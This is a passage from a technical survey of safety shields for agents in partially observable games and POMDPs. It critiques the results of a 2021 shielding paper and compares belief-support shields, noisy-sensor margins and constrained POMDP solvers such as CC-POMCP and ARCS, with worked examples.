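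On the small map, the drone needs 12.35 expected steps in the separated model and 26.11 in the joint one. This is odd, because the joint result ought to be no worse. In the joint model, the drone has more actions to choose from, since it is not restricted to safe ones, and more information, since it sees the balloon. The balloon's moves also do not change the drone's position on the map. By the paper's Theorem 1, the drone could copy the policy from the reward POMDP and need the same 12.35 steps.

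The gap may arise because the joint model counts the opponent's turns as steps. Doubling 12.35 gives 24.70, close to 26.11, but doubling 42.04 gives 84.08, well above the 67.12 steps reported for the medium map. The solver may also have found a poorer approximation for the larger model, or the two models may differ in some other way. The paper doesn't mention the gap, so the results can't be used to compare policy quality.

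### Did the restriction enter the reward calculation?

The POMDP results seem not to depend on the permissive policy, although according to the paper, the POMDP column gives the time to find the best policy among those that the permissive policy allows. On the small drone map, changing the window from 3 to 4 raises the number of permitted relative positions from 8 to 15, but the POMDP's size, running time and result stay the same. The two rules for the car also share a single set of POMDP numbers, even though they forbid different actions.

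The running times are identical to a hundredth of a second, which suggests that the team reported one computation twice. The best values alone could match by coincidence if neither restriction affected the best route. The original table has ditto marks in these entries. Most likely, the team solved each reward POMDP once, without the restriction, and applied the permissive policy afterwards.

This would also fit the car's behaviour in CARLA, where the speeding rule makes the car leave its usual route, which probably affects the expected result. If 6.42 is the value of the usual route, it does not measure how well the safe car does.

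A rough calculation for the sampling robot supports the same conclusion. It ignores discounting, since the paper gives no discount factor. If each rock is equally likely to be good or bad, as in the original RockSample, a robot with unlimited charge would do best to keep checking a rock until it had two more reports of one kind than of the other, and sample it only if most were "good". This earns about 7.6 per rock after subtracting the penalties for checking and sampling, or about 22.8 for three rocks. If the third rock's room adjoins one of the two connecting rooms, a tour from the first station takes seven moves, which reduces the total to about 15.8.

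Now add the battery limit. At the rock two moves from the first station, the robot has to check on one trip and sample on the next. The first trip costs 5. Half the time it brings a "good" report, and the second trip then costs another 5 and earns 15 on average. The expected total is

$$-5 + \tfrac12(15-5) = 0.$$

The robot could save a little by shutting down at the rock instead of returning, but this rock would still be worth far less than 7.6. The published result of 14.96 is close to the value for unlimited charge, which suggests that the model left out the charge limit, although this calculation relies on guesses about the layout and the discount factor. A POMDP with 56 states also has too few states to track the charge level.

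The published results therefore probably overstate how well the agents perform once the safety rule applies.

### Later tests

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a later test of the complete method. Badings and colleagues, including Jansen, cite the 2021 paper when they introduce this class of games but report no new experiments with it. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* splits some shields into factors to handle larger problems, but tests them on POMDPs, which have no opponent.

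*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several shields, including one called "Carr's shield". Despite the shared name, this is a later method that tracks the belief support, not the 2021 method, so the results are not evidence about the separation of features.

The 2025 paper on compositional shields by Carr and colleagues also uses belief supports and reports tests on four other tasks. Its timings give some idea of how much computation full observability of the safety features saves. For the rover with noisy battery and position sensors, computing a single shield for the whole task took 6 seconds with 270 states and 816 seconds with 1,201 states. With 4,609 states, the computation did not finish within 100,000 seconds, but splitting the task into smaller parts reduced the time to 860 seconds.

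By comparison, the car's safety game with 1,048 states took 5.31 seconds in 2021, on a slower machine. The tasks differ, and the rover's shield also has to keep the goal within reach, so the ratio of the times means little. But the rover's times rise much faster than its number of states, as expected for an algorithm that works with sets of possible states instead of single states.

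## What if safety depends on something hidden or misread?

The 2021 method gives the agent a table of allowed actions, with one row for each combination of features that it sees exactly. The agent doesn't know which row applies if safety depends on a hidden feature, and it may use the wrong row if a sensor errs.

Suppose a robot reaches a fork where it can neither stop nor turn round. A pit lies on the left branch in state $A$ and on the right branch in state $B$. Each action is safe in one of the states, but a robot that can't tell the states apart has no safe action at the fork.

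### Playing the safety game on sets of states

To handle hidden dangers, an algorithm can solve the safety game on belief supports instead of single states. Let $U$ be the set of states the agent may be in, and let $\text{Next}(s,a)$ contain every state that can follow $s$ once the agent has taken action $a$ and the opponent has replied in any way. If the agent then observes $z$, its new set is

$$U_{a,z} = \{s' : s' \in \text{Next}(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in U, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0\}.$$

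We treat forbidden states as permanent, so that a violation during the opponent's turn still counts at the agent's next turn. The algorithm deletes every set that contains a forbidden state and then works backwards as before. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the collection of sets that remain, the allowed actions are

$$\omega(U) = \{a : U_{a,z} \in \mathcal{W} \text{ for every observation } z \text{ that can occur}\}.$$

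An allowed action has to be safe in every state in $U$, but that is not enough. At the entrance to the passage, driving in is safe in both $A$ and $B$ for a robot that can see the pit, because it can choose the correct branch later. A robot that can't see the pit reaches the fork with the set $\{A,B\}$, for which no action is allowed. The algorithm therefore deletes this set and forbids driving in. If a sign at the entrance always showed the pit's position correctly, the robot could read it and enter.

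Most tools for this calculation take a POMDP as input, which has no opponent. For safety alone, the opponent can be replaced by a random player that gives each of the opponent's actions a positive probability, as the coin toss did in the corridor. This replacement fails for goals, because a real opponent might block the way forever, while a random one would eventually leave it open.

### Why the number of sets explodes

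Twelve states that look alike can form 4,095 non-empty sets. If the agent can see a feature with three values, and each value leaves four hidden possibilities, there are 15 sets per value, or 45 in total. If the hidden part doesn't affect safety, the algorithm can drop it and work with three states, which is the saving the 2021 method gets from its assumptions.

The sampling robot's safety game has 84 states. If the rules forbade sampling a bad rock, the algorithm would have to consider the 255 non-empty sets of rock combinations for each state, or 21,420 in total, which a computer can manage. With six rocks instead of three, there would be about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets for each visible state.

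The agent only has to keep track of one set at a time, which takes little computation. Working out in advance which sets are safe takes much more.

### Searching for simple policies

If a set is safe, so is every subset of it, because the same policy still works when fewer states are possible. A program therefore needs to store only the largest safe sets. The union of two safe sets is safe only if a single policy is safe for both, and no such policy exists for $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$.

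A simple policy often suffices, even though the worst case requires exponential memory. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) look for policies with little or no memory. They translate the search into a formula whose true-or-false variables record, for example, whether the policy may take a given action after a given observation. The user chooses the policy's size in advance, and a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true, finds a policy of that size if one exists.

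*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), by Junges, Jansen and Seshia, repeats this search to build a large collection of safe sets. Once the solver finds a policy that works from some sets, the program adds a shortcut, in effect a new action that means "follow this policy from now on". The next search only has to find a way to reach a set where a shortcut works. The program stops when the solver finds no policy that adds a new set.

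In the tests, agents on grids must avoid forbidden states and reach a goal with probability one. The table compares the search with a full calculation over all belief supports for five of the twelve test cases. Each run had a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

| Task | States | Belief supports | Search (seconds) | Full calculation (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Find an exit among traps, 6×6 grid | 37 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 2 | 6 |
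| Find an exit among traps, 8×8 grid | 65 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 30 | out of memory |
| Rover with noisy position and battery sensors | 270 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 6 | 219 |
| Collect a rock that may be dangerous | 816 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 753 | timed out |
| Keep away from patrols | 13,021 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 745 | timed out |

The search finished in all twelve cases, while the full calculation finished in only three. In the rock task, a safe policy exists only because the agent can inspect a rock from the next cell and learn for certain whether it is dangerous.

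The search is sound, meaning that every set it reports is safe, but it is not complete. It may miss safe sets that need a more complicated policy, and the agent then loses some safe actions. Junges, Jansen and Seshia report that the search found all the safe sets in their benchmarks, which is encouraging for similar tasks but doesn't guarantee the same result for others.

### Dividing the state space

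Another way to save work is to divide a large task into parts. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* does this for a robot that crosses several rooms on a slippery floor. The algorithm starts with the room that contains the goal and computes its safe sets. In a neighbouring room, the robot then aims to reach one of these sets. The algorithm continues from room to room and updates a room whenever a neighbour's safe sets change.

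Computing a single shield for the whole task did not finish within an hour in three of the nine test cases. The factored version finished in all nine, including a rock-sampling task with 1.2 million states. On the largest refuelling task, the planner entered forbidden states 192 times per run on average without a shield and never with one.

How the planner uses the shield has a large effect on reward. The simpler method removes unsafe actions from the current move, then simulates later moves without the shield. The planner may then choose a plan that depends on a route the shield will later block, as can also happen when the reward POMDP leaves out the opponent's features. The other method applies the shield to every simulated move as well. In a refuelling task on a 9×9 grid, the average return was −262 when the shield was applied only to the current move and 905 when it was also applied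 to the simulated moves.

Dividing the task can also remove safe actions. In one example from the paper, the only safe way out of a cell is to go back into the previous room, gain a better position and return. The room-by-room calculation misses this route because the previous room, considered alone, has no guaranteed way forward.

The planner also departs from the theory by representing its belief with a sample of states, starting with 10,000 in the tests. If the robot is in a dangerous state with probability 1 in 100,000, the sample misses that state about 90% of the time, and the shield then checks a set that is too small. The paper acknowledges this risk and relies on a large enough sample. Updating the exact support alongside the samples would remove the risk but would require one set update per move.

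In their 2025 paper on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues also divide the states into regions. Each region's model includes the outside states that the agent can reach from the region in one step, and treats them as end points. The agent may take an action only if the shield of every region that overlaps its belief support allows it.

Their theorem guarantees that no permitted run enters a forbidden state, but the agent may still run out of permitted actions. Suppose that a state just outside a region is not forbidden but leads unavoidably to one that is. The first region's shield lets the agent go there, because its model ends there, and the next region's shield then has no safe action to permit. Working backwards from rooms already solved, as the room-by-room method does, avoids this problem.

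On small tasks, the division saves little or nothing. The smallest trap grid took 2 seconds in parts and 1 second as a whole. On a 10×10 grid, dividing the task cut the time from 598 seconds to 55. Depending on the task, the largest listed model that only the divided method could solve has 1.6 to 5.1 times as many states as the largest that a single shield could handle. This is a smaller gain than Carr and colleagues claim when they write that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones.

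### Remembering only what matters

If positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible belief supports, so no program can list them all. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* presents a tool, Verena, that looks for a few numbers that summarize everything the agent needs to remember.

In the paper's example, a robot flies towards a wall with two openings, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The wall is seven steps away, and the robot can change its height by at most 1 per step. It knows only that its starting height is between 0 and 6. After the first step, a beacon reports its height with an error of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and the robot never learns which.

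If the beacon reports 3.5, the true height is 2.5 or 4.5. The robot descends by 2, which puts it at 0.5 or 2.5. Both heights are inside an opening, so the robot gets through without learning its true height. It only has to remember one number, the beacon's report adjusted for the robot's later movements, and move until that number is 1.5.

Verena finds such a number in two stages. It first explores short safe histories and, for each one, writes a formula for the states that remain possible. Many of these formulas differ only in their constants, so Verena replaces the constants with variables, which become the agent's memory. In the second stage, it solves a fully visible safety game on the memory values, in which the agent chooses an action and how to update its memory. If this game has no solution, Verena returns to the first stage and examines longer histories.

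Small details of the agent's sensors can change what it must remember. In one of the tests, a program sends data over a network link of unknown capacity and learns the capacity by trying higher rates. If it receives reports of lost data at once, it needs to remember only an upper and a lower limit on the capacity. If the reports come one round late, it must also remember the rate whose result it is waiting for.

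The test set contains 30 games with continuous states and actions. A safe strategy exists in 20 of them but not in the other 10. Verena gave the correct answer in 29 games, with a median time of 15.6 seconds and a time limit of 300 seconds. In a larger set of 45 games, it solved 44, but it solved 27 when the researchers replaced the learned memory with a record of the last two or three observations.

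The tool may run forever on some games because the general problem with infinitely many states is undecidable. It also looks only for safety, not reward. An agent could use its memory values as visible safety features in a method like the one from 2021, but nobody appears to have tested this combination.

### Several agents that cannot communicate

In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis object that the 2021 method needs one agent to observe everything relevant to safety. They study teams in which each agent sees something different, no agent sees everything, and the agents can't exchange messages. An example is two warehouse robots that see each other only at close range.

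The 2021 method controls a single agent, so the objection does not reveal an error in it. But the method can't be extended to a team simply by giving each member its own copy. Each agent would treat its teammates as opponents and would still need to see all the features that affect safety.

The alternative starts with a shield for an imaginary controller that sees the full state and chooses everyone's actions. The algorithm then splits this shield into one per agent. Each agent's shield depends only on what that agent observes, and any combination of actions that the separate shields allow must be safe for the team.

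The split must take into account what each agent can observe. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. They must choose the same number in one state and different numbers in another, and only the first agent can tell which state they are in. If the algorithm tells the first agent always to choose 0, the second would have to choose 0 in one state and 1 in the other, which it can't do. If the second agent always chooses 0 instead, the first can adjust its own choice and the team stays safe.

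The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues use a satisfiability solver to choose one. Their algorithm always stops, but it sometimes fails to find a safe set of shields when one exists. No algorithm that always stops can avoid such failures, because the general problem is undecidable.

The tests used small grids where robots must not collide. When robots could see each other up to two cells away, even a simple split worked. In a harder task, robots saw only adjacent cells unless they switched on a flashlight, which then had to recharge. Only the solver found shields for this task. On a 6×6 grid with a recharge time of five steps, letting the shields use the previous step raised the average reward from −20.6 to 56.0, compared with 81.6 for a shield with full observability.

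The guarantee holds only if every agent obeys its shield. A robot that belongs to someone else, or whose shield has failed, counts as an opponent again.

### Sensors with a limited error

A safety feature becomes hidden when its sensor reports it slightly wrongly. If the error has a known limit, the state can still be split into a visible part and a hidden part. Ong and colleagues, who introduced the mixed-observability model, treat the reading $o$ as the visible part and the error $\delta$, the difference between the true value and the reading, as the hidden part.

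This is not yet enough for the 2021 method, because whether the state is forbidden now depends on $\delta$. The designer can restore safety separability by widening the forbidden set. If the error is at most $\epsilon$, the agent must avoid every reading that could conceal a forbidden value:

$$B_\epsilon = \{o : o + \delta \in B \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } |\delta| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The safety game must also allow for changes in the error. If an action changes the true value by $c$, the reading may change by anything from $c - 2\epsilon$ to $c + 2\epsilon$, because the error can jump from one extreme to the other.

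These margins can add up to far more caution than necessary. For example, suppose the robot in the corridor with one charger and a five-unit battery starts with an unknown charge, and its gauge may be wrong by one unit. It needs at least three units when it is two steps from the charger. If the gauge reads 4, the robot has at least three units and can safely set off.

After one step, the robot still has at least two units of battery, but the gauge may now show 1. On its own, a reading of 1 could mean that the battery is empty, so the widened forbidden set includes that reading. A safety game that contains only the current reading therefore forbids the robot from being two steps away, even with a reading of 5.

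Remembering one number solves the problem. Let $\ell$ be the lowest charge the robot could have, and let $g'$ be the next reading. After an action that uses one unit, the new lower limit is

$$\ell' = \max(\ell - 1,\; g' - 1).$$

The robot knows $\ell$ exactly, so it can use $\ell$ as a visible safety feature. Extra charge never makes an action unsafe here, so the robot can use the same table of allowed actions, with $\ell$ in place of the true charge. For example, two steps from the charger, it may continue if $\ell$ is at least 3.

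In the example of the wall with two openings, a simple margin fails even with memory. A beacon reading of 1.5 means the height is 0.5 or 2.5, both safe. Treating the error as anything between $-1$ and $+1$ would add all the heights in between, including those where the robot hits the wall. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* uses this comparison to show that a description of the agent's uncertainty may include some impossible states, but not those that would make a safe plan look unsafe.

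If the error is large enough, no strategy is safe, no matter how it uses memory. Verena's tests include six problems in which a drone must stay within a safe region despite noisy position readings and disturbances, and three of them have no safe strategy. The same is true of two of the four problems in which a lander with unreliable touchdown sensors must decide when to shut down its engine. A designer who has a proof that no safe strategy exists knows that the system needs a better sensor or a less demanding rule.

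### Sensors that are occasionally wrong

Many sensors have no useful limit on their error. A camera that recognises traffic lights may be right nearly always and then mistake red for green. If the chance of a misreading is 0.1% per step, independently each time, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

Not every misreading leads to a violation, but a guarantee of probability zero no longer follows.

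Belief supports don't restore the guarantee either, because a noisy sensor may never shrink them. If the sign at the entrance to the passage is wrong 0.1% of the time, both positions of the pit remain possible whatever the sign shows, so the shield doesn't let the robot enter. If every reading is possible in every state, the shield allows the same actions as it would with the sensor switched off.

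To use such a sensor, the designer has to accept a small probability of failure. The original safety game gives a simple upper bound on this probability. Until the first misreading, the agent looks up the correct actions and stays safe, so if each reading is wrong with probability at most $p$, the probability of a violation within $T$ steps is at most $pT$. To keep this bound at or below 1% over 1,000 steps, $p$ must be at most 1 in 100,000. The bound is often too pessimistic because some misreadings do no harm, for example a misread charge level when the battery is nearly full.

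Repeated readings can greatly reduce the risk if their errors are independent. Suppose a robot at the entrance reads the sign twice, enters only if the two readings agree, and otherwise starts again. It will then be wrong about one time in a million. Over 1,000 such passages, the probability of falling into a pit is about 0.1%, compared with 63% with a single reading each time. Rereading doesn't help if someone has painted the sign wrongly, and averaging doesn't remove a fixed bias in the beacon.

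A belief gives more precise guarantees than a count of misreadings. If a policy is almost-surely safe from every state in a set $\Theta$, then it is safe with probability at least $b(\Theta)$, the total probability that the belief assigns to $\Theta$, even if the agent might be in a state outside $\Theta$. For example, if the pit is equally likely to be on either side and the sign then shows it on the left, $b(\{A\}) = 0.999$, so going right is safe with probability 0.999.

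*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses a limit of this kind for tasks with long-run goals, such as repeatedly visiting one of two places. Its planner looks for beliefs that give high probability to sets from which success is certain. This approach avoids the general threshold problem, which is undecidable, because it needs only a proven lower limit on the probability of success, not the exact value.

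The agent can't just add up the probabilities of all states that are individually safe. At the fork, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are both safe sets, with total probability 1, but no action is safe in both states. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier method that makes this mistake. It rewards the agent for reaching states from which it could succeed if it could see everything, even when those states look alike and require different actions.

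All these probabilities depend on an error rate that someone has to measure. If a sensor makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a mistake. The designer can include the remaining uncertainty in the model. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, for example, builds shields from models that specify some probabilities only as ranges.

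Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, turns test data into an error margin without assuming a particular distribution of errors. The designer measures the sensor's error in $n$ tests and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The designer then sets the margin $\epsilon$ to the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, which covers the next error with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 999 tests and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is the 990th smallest error. The designer can then widen the forbidden set by $\epsilon$ as before.

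The margin's guarantee applies to a single reading, but a mission takes many. To keep the probability of any error exceeding the margin to at most 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer can set $\alpha$ to 1 in 100,000. This requires at least 99,999 tests. With exactly 99,999, the margin equals the largest error in any test, so one extreme error could make it so wide that no safe action remains.

Conformal prediction also assumes that the test data resemble the readings the agent will get later. Those readings depend on the agent's own policy, which determines where it goes, and in a game they also depend on the opponent. If a pedestrian happens to walk where the camera is least accurate, the camera can be wrong most of the time despite a low average error rate. To protect against every opponent, the designer needs a limit on the error that holds in each state the opponent can bring about, not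 just on average over the test data.

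## How does this compare with constrained POMDPs?

A designer who accepts a small probability of failure can write it into the model as a budget. The standard model for this is the constrained POMDP, which gives each action in each state a cost $C(s,a)$ as well as a reward. The task is

$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_t\right] \le c,$$

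where $c$ is the budget. A model can have several costs, each with its own budget. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, give the example of maintaining bridges and aircraft. The operator wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the probability of a structural failure below, say, one in a million, and has only imperfect inspections to go by.

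The budget limits an average over runs, so a single run can cost more. Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to limit the probability of a disaster instead. Entering a forbidden state costs 1 and ends the run, everything else costs 0, and the cost has no discount. The expected cost is then the probability of ever reaching the forbidden set $B$, and the constraint becomes

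$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever reaches } B) \le \delta.$$

A POMDP with a limit of this kind is chance-constrained. The limit often covers only a fixed number of steps. Discounting the cost would weaken the limit. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a crash at step 59 adds less than 0.05 to the discounted cost, so a policy certain to crash at that step would meet a budget of 0.05.

### A choice between two routes

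Suppose an agent can take a risky route, with an expected reward of 10 and a crash probability of 0.1, or a safe route with a reward of 4. A shield removes the risky route, so the agent earns 4. If a constrained POMDP instead limits the crash probability to 0.05, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose its route. Its crash probability is then 0.05 and its expected reward is 7, the highest possible under that limit.

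A budget can therefore make randomness necessary. An agent that had to choose one route without randomizing could stay within the budget only by taking the safe one. A POMDP without a budget has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

The designer could also set a penalty $\lambda$ per crash and let the agent maximise its reward minus the penalty. The risky route is then worth $10 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent takes it if the penalty is below 60 and avoids it if the penalty is above 60. At exactly 60, both routes and every mix of them are worth 4, so no penalty makes the even mix the only best choice. If the crash probability were 0.001 with the same rewards, the penalty would have to exceed 6,000 to keep the agent off the risky route.

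### How solvers handle the budget

Isom and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds long plans out of short ones. An ordinary POMDP solver stores the expected reward of each plan from every state. Theirs also stores the expected cost. In each round, the algorithm

1. forms new plans, each with a first action and one stored plan for every observation that may follow,
2. calculates the expected reward and cost of each new plan from every state, and
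3. discards any plan that is not the best affordable choice at some belief.

The third step is harder than in an ordinary POMDP, where a linear program can determine whether to discard a plan. In a constrained POMDP, a competing plan matters only at beliefs where it stays within the budget. Expressing this condition requires yes-or-no variables, so each test becomes a mixed-integer program. Isom and colleagues recommend the method only for problems of modest size. The method also chooses a single plan for each belief, so in the route example it would take the safe route and earn 4.

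Their test problem is to raise an alarm soon after a signal changes, with a false-alarm probability of at most 20%. They report a policy that raises the alarm once the probability of a change exceeds 40%, but this policy can't meet the limit. No reading is more than four times as likely after the change as before it, so the probability can be at most about 73% when it first passes 40%, and at least 27% of alarms are false. The calculation ran for only four rounds, so it left out later false alarms, which probably explains the error.

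Poupart and colleagues use a linear program. Its variables $y(b,a)$ are the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ at belief $b$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_{b,a} y(b,a)\,R(b,a) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{a} y(b',a) = [b' = b_0] + \gamma \sum_{b,a} y(b,a)\Pr(b' \mid b,a) \quad \text{for each } b', \\
& \sum_{b,a} y(b,a)\,C(b,a) \le c, \qquad y(b,a) \ge 0.
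\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket is 1 for the starting belief $b_0$ and 0 otherwise, so the first constraint makes the agent leave each belief as often as it arrives there. At belief $b$, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to $y(b,a)$. The route example has only two variables, and both are 0.5 in the solution. Solving the program also gives the dual value of the budget constraint, which here is 60 per crash.

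The program is exact if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. Otherwise, it uses a finite set of beliefs and represents the others as weighted mixes of them. This approximation can understate the cost, so Poupart and colleagues calculate the true cost of the resulting policy. If it is over budget, they lower the budget in the program until the true cost is within the original budget. On nine test problems with up to 1,945 states and a time limit of about 1,000 seconds, they found a policy within the budget every time. An earlier method, constrained point-based value iteration, found none on five of the nine.

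Both methods need to know all the probabilities in the model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, need only a simulator. Their planner, CC-POMCP, adds a price on cost to POMCP, which simulates possible futures before each move. It repeats three steps:

1. Simulate a run from the current belief. After each history $h$, choose the action with the highest value of $Q_R(h,a) - \lambda Q_C(h,a)$, plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. Here $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the estimated future reward and cost.
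2. Update these estimates along the simulated run.
3. Raise the price $\lambda$ if the estimated cost at the start of the search is over budget, and lower it if the cost is under budget.

*Threshold UCT* (2024) explains that each fixed Lagrange multiplier gives one point on the trade-off between cost and reward, and that a higher multiplier makes the agent more cautious. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) criticises the third step because the multiplier responds only to the cost at the start of the search, and proposes a recursive correction.

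Other solvers estimate risk or represent history differently. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) trains neural networks to estimate the probability of failure from a belief, and limits that probability during the search. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a fixed number of the most recent actions and observations as the state, instead of a belief.

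### A budget of exactly zero

A constrained POMDP has no opponent, but it can include one as part of chance. Let $\tau$ be a policy for the opponent that gives every available action a probability above zero in every state. Then for each policy $\sigma_1$ of the agent,

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\tau}(\text{reach } B) = 0 \iff \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(\text{reach } B) = 0 \ \text{ for every } \sigma_2.$$

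One direction is immediate, because $\tau$ is itself one of the opponent's policies. For the other, suppose that some opponent policy $\sigma_2$ makes the probability of reaching $B$ positive. Then some finite run $\rho$ into $B$ has a positive probability, which is the product of three factors:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(\rho) = p_{\text{chance}}(\rho)\; p_{\sigma_1}(\rho)\; p_{\sigma_2}(\rho).$$

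The factors are the products of the probabilities of the chance events (including the agent's observations), the agent's actions and the opponent's actions, respectively. Replacing $\sigma_2$ with $\tau$ changes only the opponent's factor. The new factor is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. The run therefore also has positive probability against $\tau$, and $\sigma_1$ exceeds the zero budget.

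A budget of exactly zero thus allows the same policies as almost-sure safety against every opponent. The exact probabilities in $\tau$ don't matter, and neither does discounting the cost, because $\gamma^t$ is positive at every step. The proof doesn't use the separability assumptions, so it also covers games with hidden dangers.

With any budget above zero, the probabilities matter. Suppose crossing a bridge causes a crash only if the opponent steps onto it at the same moment, and the model gives this a probability of 1%. A budget of 0.05 then permits crossing, but if the real opponent always steps onto the bridge at that moment, the agent crashes every time it crosses. A zero budget forbids crossing whether the probability is 1% or 100%.

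Carr and colleagues do not compare their method with constrained POMDPs, but they came close. In their joint model, the opponent moves at random. If they had added a crash budget of zero to that model, an exact solution would have been safe against every opponent.

### Where the methods differ at zero

The equivalence holds for exact solutions, but solvers for constrained POMDPs usually approximate. For example, the robot described earlier can't stop or turn round at a fork and doesn't know which branch has the pit. Suppose the linear program includes the two beliefs in which the robot is certain where the pit is, but not the belief that gives each branch a probability of one half. The program represents this missing belief as an even mix of the two certain ones. The robot knows which way to go in each of those, so the program calculates a crash probability of zero and lets the robot enter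 the fork. There, the resulting policy picks one of the two certain beliefs at random and acts on it, so the robot crashes half the time.

Calculating the true cost would reveal this mistake. Correcting it requires adding the missing belief to the program, which the algorithm of Poupart and colleagues may do in a later round. Lowering the budget would not correct it, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

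Tree search can overlook rare dangers. If an action leads to a crash with probability 1 in 5,000, then 1,000 simulations of it contain no crash about 82% of the time. When the search does find crashes, it raises the penalty for them. If the limit on expected crashes is zero, the penalty never comes down, because the estimate can't be below the limit. But the penalty is still finite when the agent has to act, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

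The backward algorithm has neither problem, because it checks which states are possible without estimating probabilities. A designer can therefore compute the shield first, which makes the budget constraint unnecessary.

The second difference is that a constrained POMDP needs probabilities for the opponent's moves to calculate the expected reward. At a budget of zero, an exact solution gives the same result as shielding the agent and then keeping the opponent's features in the planning model.

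The methods also differ in computation, because the constrained POMDP keeps all the features in one model. The 2021 method avoids this only if the agent can observe every safety feature.

### When an average permits recklessness

A positive budget can lead to strange behaviour. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but a 50% chance of being rocky. Driving over rocks causes 10 units of wheel damage, and the budget is 5. The rover has a sensor that detects whether tunnel A is rocky and is right 80% of the time.

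The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" report and 2 after a "not rocky" report. The average is 5, so a policy that always takes tunnel A stays within the budget, and in a simplified version of the problem it is the best policy. But half the time the report is "rocky", and the rover enters tunnel A with an expected cost well over the budget, even though it could take tunnel B, which has no rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The coin toss between the two routes has the same flaw, because once the rover is on the risky route, its crash probability is twice the budget.

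Averages can hide violations across scenarios too. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet an average limit by never breaking a rule in easy scenarios and often breaking it in a hard one. If a policy breaks a rule half the time in one of ten equally likely scenarios and never in the other nine, its average violation rate is 5%. A separate limit for each scenario prevents this.

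Ho and colleagues propose to enforce the budget after every history that the agent can reach:

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C(b_t) \le c.$$

Here $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost so far and $V_C(b_t)$ is the expected future cost from the current belief. Equivalently, the agent keeps a running budget $d_t$, which starts at $c$ and changes with each action:

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The expected future cost must never exceed the running budget. Under this rule, the rover may enter tunnel A after a "not rocky" report but not after a "rocky" one. The policy also doesn't need to randomize, because every option it might pick at random must stay within the budget on its own. In the route example, an agent with a budget of 0.05 takes the safe route and earns 4, but with a budget of 0.1 it may take the risky route and earn 10.

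Their algorithm, ARCS, searches a tree of possible histories. It first approximates the policy with the lowest expected cost, which shows whether the agent can still stay within budget from a given point. It then cuts off branches that are certain to exceed the running budget and looks for the highest reward among the rest. If ARCS finishes, its policy meets the constraint and is close to optimal, but on some problems it may never finish.

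The table compares ARCS with CGCP, a solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans after every step. A run is over budget if its running budget ever falls below zero. No ARCS run was over budget.

| Task | CGCP: reward | CGCP: runs over budget | CGCP with replanning: reward | CGCP with replanning: runs over budget | ARCS: reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
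| Tiger behind a door | −1.69 | 75% | −2.98 | 14% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 1.68 | 78% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 18% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 20% | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 31% | 1.03 |

CGCP succeeds at its own task, since its average cost was close to the budget or below it in every case, and it violates only the stricter rule. The reward lost to the stricter rule ranges from almost nothing with seven rocks to more than a third with eight. In the cave, replanning removes the violations but gives a worse reward than ARCS. The rover sets out because it expects to take tunnel A whatever the sensor shows, and then changes its plan after a "rocky" report.

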